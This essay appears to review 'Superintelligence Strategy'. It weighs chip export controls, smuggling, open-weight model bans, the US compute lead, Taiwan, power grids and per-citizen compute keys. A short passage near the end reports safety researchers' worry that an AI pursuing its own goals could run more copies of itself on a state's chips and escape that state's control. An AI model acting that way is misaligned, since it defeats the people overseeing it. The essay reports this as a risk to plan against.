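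A bigger weakness is that the model from one training run can be copied for any number of users, while every bomb needs its own uranium. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips (640 gigabytes). An inspection system is unlikely to find every group of eight chips.

A developer can also imitate a model without having its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have been blocking it, and a person familiar with Z.AI told reporters that the two companies' safeguards had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. AI companies can evidently make distillation harder, but export officials can't restrict it unless they also control access to the models.

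China's own chipmaking is a serious problem for American controls, but less of one for the comparison with uranium, because countries can also build their own centrifuges. American licensing can do little to restrict chips that China designs and makes itself, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that China invests as much in its chip industry every year as the United States committed in the entire CHIPS Act.

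### What Washington has done

The United States has used several of the paper's proposed tools since it came out, but mainly against China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop them from using remote access to get around the existing limits on shipments.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in a guide for clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about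 760 of them reach the threshold. Linked data centers count as one. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts at unconnected sites, but it would struggle to use them for one large training run.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

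The Beijing company Moonshot AI usually leaves about six months between major releases, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. The forecast is for the worst case, and it will be hard to tell whether chip restrictions caused any delay because the crackdown on distillation is happening at the same time. Still, it suggests that access to chips can limit how quickly a capable laboratory releases new models, even one known for working cheaply.

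Smuggling weakens these limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with its chips into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In November 2025, the US Justice Department accused four people of sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through other countries. The next month it announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, which is a little over 5,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. These figures leave out any smuggling that investigators missed. Four hundred A100s would be too few to train a leading model, but more than enough for a small group that only wanted to run one.

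Congress may soon add to the controls. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, and Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support on 3 December. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of the Dutch and Japanese machines that China needs to make its own advanced chips.

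The Chip Security Act is closest to the paper's proposal. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose a location check or a periodic audit. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits don't have to be random, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the auditors came. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving unannounced or at short notice. The objection is sound, and the department could meet it by combining surprise visits with location checks.

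### Models that anyone can download

Because running a model takes so few chips, keeping dangerous weights from spreading matters more for stopping terrorists than any of the chip measures. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention. They accept that open weights have benefits, including for safety research, and would test models before release rather than ban all open weights.

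Testing would have to account for what users can do to a model after its release. They can remove its safeguards and train it further on virology papers, so a model just below the limit at release might exceed it a month later. The agreement would also need nearly every capable developer to comply, since a single release above the limit would be enough to defeat its purpose.

By some measures, open-weight models may already have passed the limit. The *Virology Capabilities Test*, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, consists of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI never released o3's weights, but by December 2026 the model was more than a year and a half old, and the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. Some open-weight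 models can probably match o3 on such a test, unless their developers kept virology out of the training data. This doesn't prove that they would give a terrorist much practical help, because making a virus takes more than answering questions well.

Governments have not adopted the ban, and developers still publish large models. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026, and Amazon released those of its Ergo model on 1 December. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk, but they proposed building up American open models in response. The new BIS rule also abolished the Biden administration's January 2025 export control on model weights. That control never applied to published weights, and the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce the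 control. Chip controls may limit the release of open models a little, since a Chinese company that trains new models more slowly has fewer to publish.

### Asking China for help while denying it chips

The nonproliferation plan needs China's cooperation because China has many advanced chips and several of the leading open-weight developers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guards its chips like fissile material, China may do the same out of self-interest. They cite the precedent of the Nunn–Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure nuclear material and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States wanted Russia to keep track of its uranium because neither country would gain if terrorists got it.

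Nunn–Lugar helped Russia guard material it already owned, and Russia was short of money and had reason to accept. But the United States is now trying to stop China from getting AI chips at all. If a Chinese official gave inspectors an honest inventory, it might reveal smuggled chips. Periodic authorization would be even harder for China to accept, since whoever issued it could shut down Chinese data centers. Beijing has denounced the measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

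The paper also mixes the two aims. It presents chip tracking as a defense against rogue actors, but its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that the American and Chinese governments both still fear a terrorist using AI with a virologist's skills, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safeguards while they were rivals. Washington and Beijing could therefore make a narrow deal in which each tracks the chips on its own territory and shares warnings about terrorist groups. To get a full inventory, Washington would probably have to offer something in return, such as legal sales of chips that China agreed to account for.

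## Would control of chips and data centers make a state powerful?

Controlling a large share of the world's AI chips would probably make a state more powerful, but how much more depends on the work that AI still can't do. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state's influence used to rest on its wealth and population, but that as AI takes over more tasks, advanced chips "may define a nation's power".

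Superintelligence Strategy argues that AI could let a state turn capital into labor. A country that wants another million engineers has to educate them or attract them from abroad, which takes years. If AI agents could do the engineers' work, the country could buy chips instead. How much work it could do would then depend on the quality of its AI and the number of chips available to run it.

Chips could supply a large AI workforce. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. If eight H100s could run 50 agents at once, each as good as a human professional, OpenAI's chips could run about 11 million agents. Since agents can work around the clock, they would do the work of some 46 million people working 40-hour weeks. With five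 agents per eight chips, the figure drops to under five million people, so a country can gain as much from more efficient AI as from more chips.

Military power could follow. A state with what the authors call "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without overcoming their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a strategic monopoly would overcome the deterrents too. The authors think superintelligence would speed up all later weapons research, and they compare the only state to have it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they add that even if superintelligence could design a working missile defense, how fast a country could build it may depend on its existing industry.

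### Compute or bottlenecks

If strong bottlenecks remain, such as the legal requirements for building a factory, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that people whose abilities are still scarce may capture most of the economic gains from AI. If AI is general enough to remove the bottlenecks, the owners of compute could capture most of the gains instead.

A simple model shows how much depends on the remaining work. Let h be the share of working time that stays at human speed, and let AI do everything else k times faster. Output then rises by a factor of

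1 / (h + (1 − h) / k).

If a share h of the work stays at human speed, AI can multiply output by at most 1/h, however fast it gets. If AI makes 80% of the work instantaneous and 20% stays at human speed, output can rise at most fivefold. If it makes 99% instantaneous, the limit is a hundredfold.

| Speed of AI at its part of the work | Output if 20% stays at human speed | Output if 1% stays at human speed |
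|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 3.6 times | 9.2 times |
| 100 times human | 4.8 times | 50 times |
| 1,000 times human | 5.0 times | 91 times |
| Instantaneous | 5 times | 100 times |

Suppose a country's AI works at 100 times human speed, and the country buys enough chips to double that. Output rises by only 2% if people still do 20% of the work, but by a third if they do 1%. If the country instead doubles the speed of the human part, perhaps by simplifying its permits, output nearly doubles in the 20% case and rises by about a third in the 1% case. So when people still do 20% of the work, whoever controls that part has much more to bargain with than someone offering extra chips. At 1% the two are about equal, and below that the chips matter more.

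Even the fivefold limit is optimistic, because it assumes that people who lose their work to AI can do the work that remains. If only a small group of specialists can do it, and they are already busy, output may hardly rise, but the specialists could demand very high pay. The remaining work could also shrink, since robots might take over some of it and customers might switch to goods that need less human work. Owners of compute also compete with each other, so much of the gain could go to their customers.

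Nobody knows how large the remainder will be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, countries may spend many years closer to the 20% case than the 1% case.

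### The American lead

The United States is far ahead in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This estimate excludes smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total.

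American companies are spending heavily to extend this lead. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, say the biggest ones will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. That is about 2% of US GDP, compared with the 0.4% Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases, some of which Meta will pay over as long as 30 years. The total also includes spending on things other than data centers, such as content licenses and Meta's consumer gadgets. Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, so they may have to slow their spending if AI earns less than they hope.

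A country with a large share of the world's AI chips can't slow its purchases for long without losing ground. Sales of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 60% of it is less than a year old. A country that held 72% of the stock and bought nothing for a year would then see its share fall to 29%.

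America's lead in models is much smaller. The top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023, according to the website *US vs China*, which cites Stanford University's AI Index. The March figure comes from Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, so it may miss differences on long, difficult tasks. In December 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones.

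So about seven times as much compute has given the United States only a modest lead in quality. This doesn't refute Hendrycks and colleagues, because when two countries' models are about equally good, the country with more chips can run more copies of its models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made this argument when it predicted that China would catch up in models that year. Revenue is consistent with the argument, since Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue understates how widely people use Chinese AI, because many of the models are free to download.

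Skilled people are another part of the American lead, but the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making immigration easier for AI scientists, separately from wider immigration reform.

### Taiwan and drone parts

If chips matter this much, relying on one island for them is dangerous. Taiwan makes over 90% of leading-edge chips, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan within a decade at 10% or more. They want Western governments to subsidize chip factories at home, even though building them there costs more. As a precedent, they cite the Manhattan Project, which spent heavily on enriching uranium at Oak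 Ridge as well as on designing the bomb at Los Alamos.

Superintelligence Strategy also argues that an invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI much more than China's and could give China a decisive advantage. An invasion could plausibly shift the balance toward China, but the shift would probably be slow. Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and a shortage of memory chips is a large part of the reason. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

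Suppose all production outside China stopped when the United States had 72 units of compute and China had 10, and that China could add 2 units a year, roughly what Huawei's current output implies. China would need 31 years to catch up, or five if it doubled its production every year. It could catch up sooner because American chips would wear out, but the United States would have some years to build factories.

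Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply. That estimate covers the effects of chips across the whole economy, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with the AI race, so both could be right. China might lose more income than the United States from an invasion and still gain ground in AI. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise with people from the US government and industries that use chips, which found generally no good short-term responses to a disruption. This supports building chip factories before a crisis.

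"Superintelligence Strategy" raises a similar concern about drones. Many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone and robot parts, which China could withhold during a war. An army that ran out of drone motors would get little use from AI that flies drones, even if the AI were excellent.

### Putting AI to use

Britain introduced the first tanks in World War I, but Germany adopted them more systematically and had overtaken Britain by World War II. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to warn that a state can make a breakthrough and still fall behind.

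Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives an even larger role to diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he describes AI competition as a marathon of diffusion and criticizes American security officials for treating it as a sprint to artificial general intelligence. He bases this view on how earlier technologies spread in Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan (Good Authority, *Who will win the AI race?*, 2025). In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025), Mazarr and Agachi also expect national power to come from applying AI to thousands of tasks, perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim.

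China may do well in such a marathon. According to the Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), China has rapidly brought AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, and may be years ahead there. But an article in War on the Rocks mentions reports that many of China's AI data centers stand unused, which suggests that buying chips is easier than using them productively.

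Steam engines and electric motors are an imperfect guide to how quickly AI will spread, because a capable AI agent could help organizations adopt it by writing the software, training the staff and redesigning the work. AI might then spread much faster than those technologies did, and compute would become the main limit again.

American companies are also spreading Chinese AI. The November 2026 report by two House committee chairs names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies adopting Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The models are cheap and easy to customize, and they work well. The chairs warn that removing them later would take years.

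Downloadable models complicate the idea that a country gains power by having the best models. An American company can run a downloaded Chinese model on American chips, and China can't take it back. The United States gets much of the economic benefit without paying for the training, though hidden flaws in a widely used model could give China some leverage.

How well a country copes with AI accidents and misuse could also matter. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should try to maximize AI's benefits minus the damage it does. Suppose country A starts first and gains 100 a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse. Country B starts three years later, gains the same amount and loses only 20. Then t years after A starts, A has 60t and B has 80(t − 3), so B catches up in year 12. Modest differences in resilience can therefore outweigh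 a head start, as Jackson says, but only if the leader doesn't use those years to win a strategic monopoly.

### Electricity and local opposition

Chips also need electricity, and some Americans object to what that electricity costs them. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers in 2026. Sofi (2026), in *The Political Constraint on America’s Data-Center Power Buildout*, traces much of the dispute to the risk that customers will pay for data centers that never open.

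PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, D.C., buys power capacity up to three years in advance. The capacity bought in one auction cost $16.4 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor calculated that it would have cost about $6.5 billion less without existing and expected data centers. About $6.2 billion of that difference came from expected demand. Forecasts can count the same data center more than once because a developer can propose one project in several places before choosing a site.

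PJM's region also has 55% of American titanium capacity, half of the aluminum capacity and 31% of the steel capacity. Companies plan data centers there that would need 48.5 gigawatts, about 30% of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. In a long war, these data centers could compete for power with the factories that supply the armed forces, making it harder to produce weapons, including any better ones that AI designed.

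These problems may slow the growth of the American lead more than they threaten the lead itself. The United States still connects new data centers to power faster than most countries, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). But delays at home make foreign sites more attractive.

### Who commands the compute?

A country's share of compute includes what its companies own as well as what its government owns. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable models, rent nearly all the hardware they use.

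Several parties would share control of a data center in Abu Dhabi that an American cloud company owns and an American AI developer rents. The Emirati government could cut off its electricity or order the operator to hand over data. The cloud company could refuse to renew the lease, and the developer decides what its models do. The US government can withhold licenses for more chips, but it can't send in inspectors whenever it likes. The site might count as Emirati when compute is classified by location, though it would count as American when classified by owner.

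Brookings warns that host countries could gain leverage over American decisions if much of the industry came to depend on foreign data centers, which are slow and expensive to move. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build some of the most advanced data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The United States may also have to defend places where its companies keep valuable chips, such as the Gulf, where Iran has struck Amazon's facilities.

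At home, the American government can tax and regulate the owners, and in an emergency it can require companies to put defense orders first. But the owners also influence the government. Hendrycks complained in November 2026 that AI companies had blocked technical rules for years. A state whose companies own most of the world's compute can draw on a strong industry, but may struggle to make that industry act against its own commercial interests.

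AI safety researchers raise the more basic objection that a state could control every data center on its territory and still lose control of the AI inside. Jackson cites Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who warn that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. If an AI pursued its own goals, more chips would let it run more copies of itself, which would weaken the state that owned the chips.

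Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang share much of this concern. They write that developers "grow" AI systems instead of designing them, and discover what the systems can do only after training. Safety work also uses compute that could speed up development, so a state that measures its power in chips has a reason to neglect it. Armed forces could lose control more gradually, if officers got used to clicking "accept" on whatever the AI recommended. The authors would require human approval for the most serious or escalatory attacks, but not for every smaller engagement.

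A large lead in compute could make this problem easier to handle, because the leader could spend more on testing and monitoring and still stay ahead. Whether it would do so depends on how secure it feels. The same lead might also convince its rivals that they had to do less testing and monitoring.

### A key for every citizen

If compute replaces labor, most people will lose the bargaining power they get from being able to stop working. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a tax on AI services with rebates for the public, but they worry that a future government could withhold the money. So they also suggest giving each person a unique key to a portion of compute, which only that person could activate or lease to others. People could then withhold their compute much as workers can strike.

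Each portion would be small. The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that is one H100 for every 55 people. One person's refusal would change nothing, so people would have to organize, as workers do in unions. Many would probably lease their portions to the highest bidder, and a few companies could end up controlling most of the compute again. Short leases that expire automatically would help by letting people change their minds.

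The keys would be most useful in the 1% case, where few people have scarce work left to withhold. If a fifth of the work still needed people, many of them would have some leverage without a key. This is a reason to introduce the keys early, while workers still have enough influence to demand them. People in countries with few chips would gain little in either case unless the countries that own the compute agreed to share it.

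A government would also have to resist overriding the keys. The system's designers could include an exception for emergencies, and a government that saw chips as the basis of its power would be tempted to use it in a confrontation with a rival.
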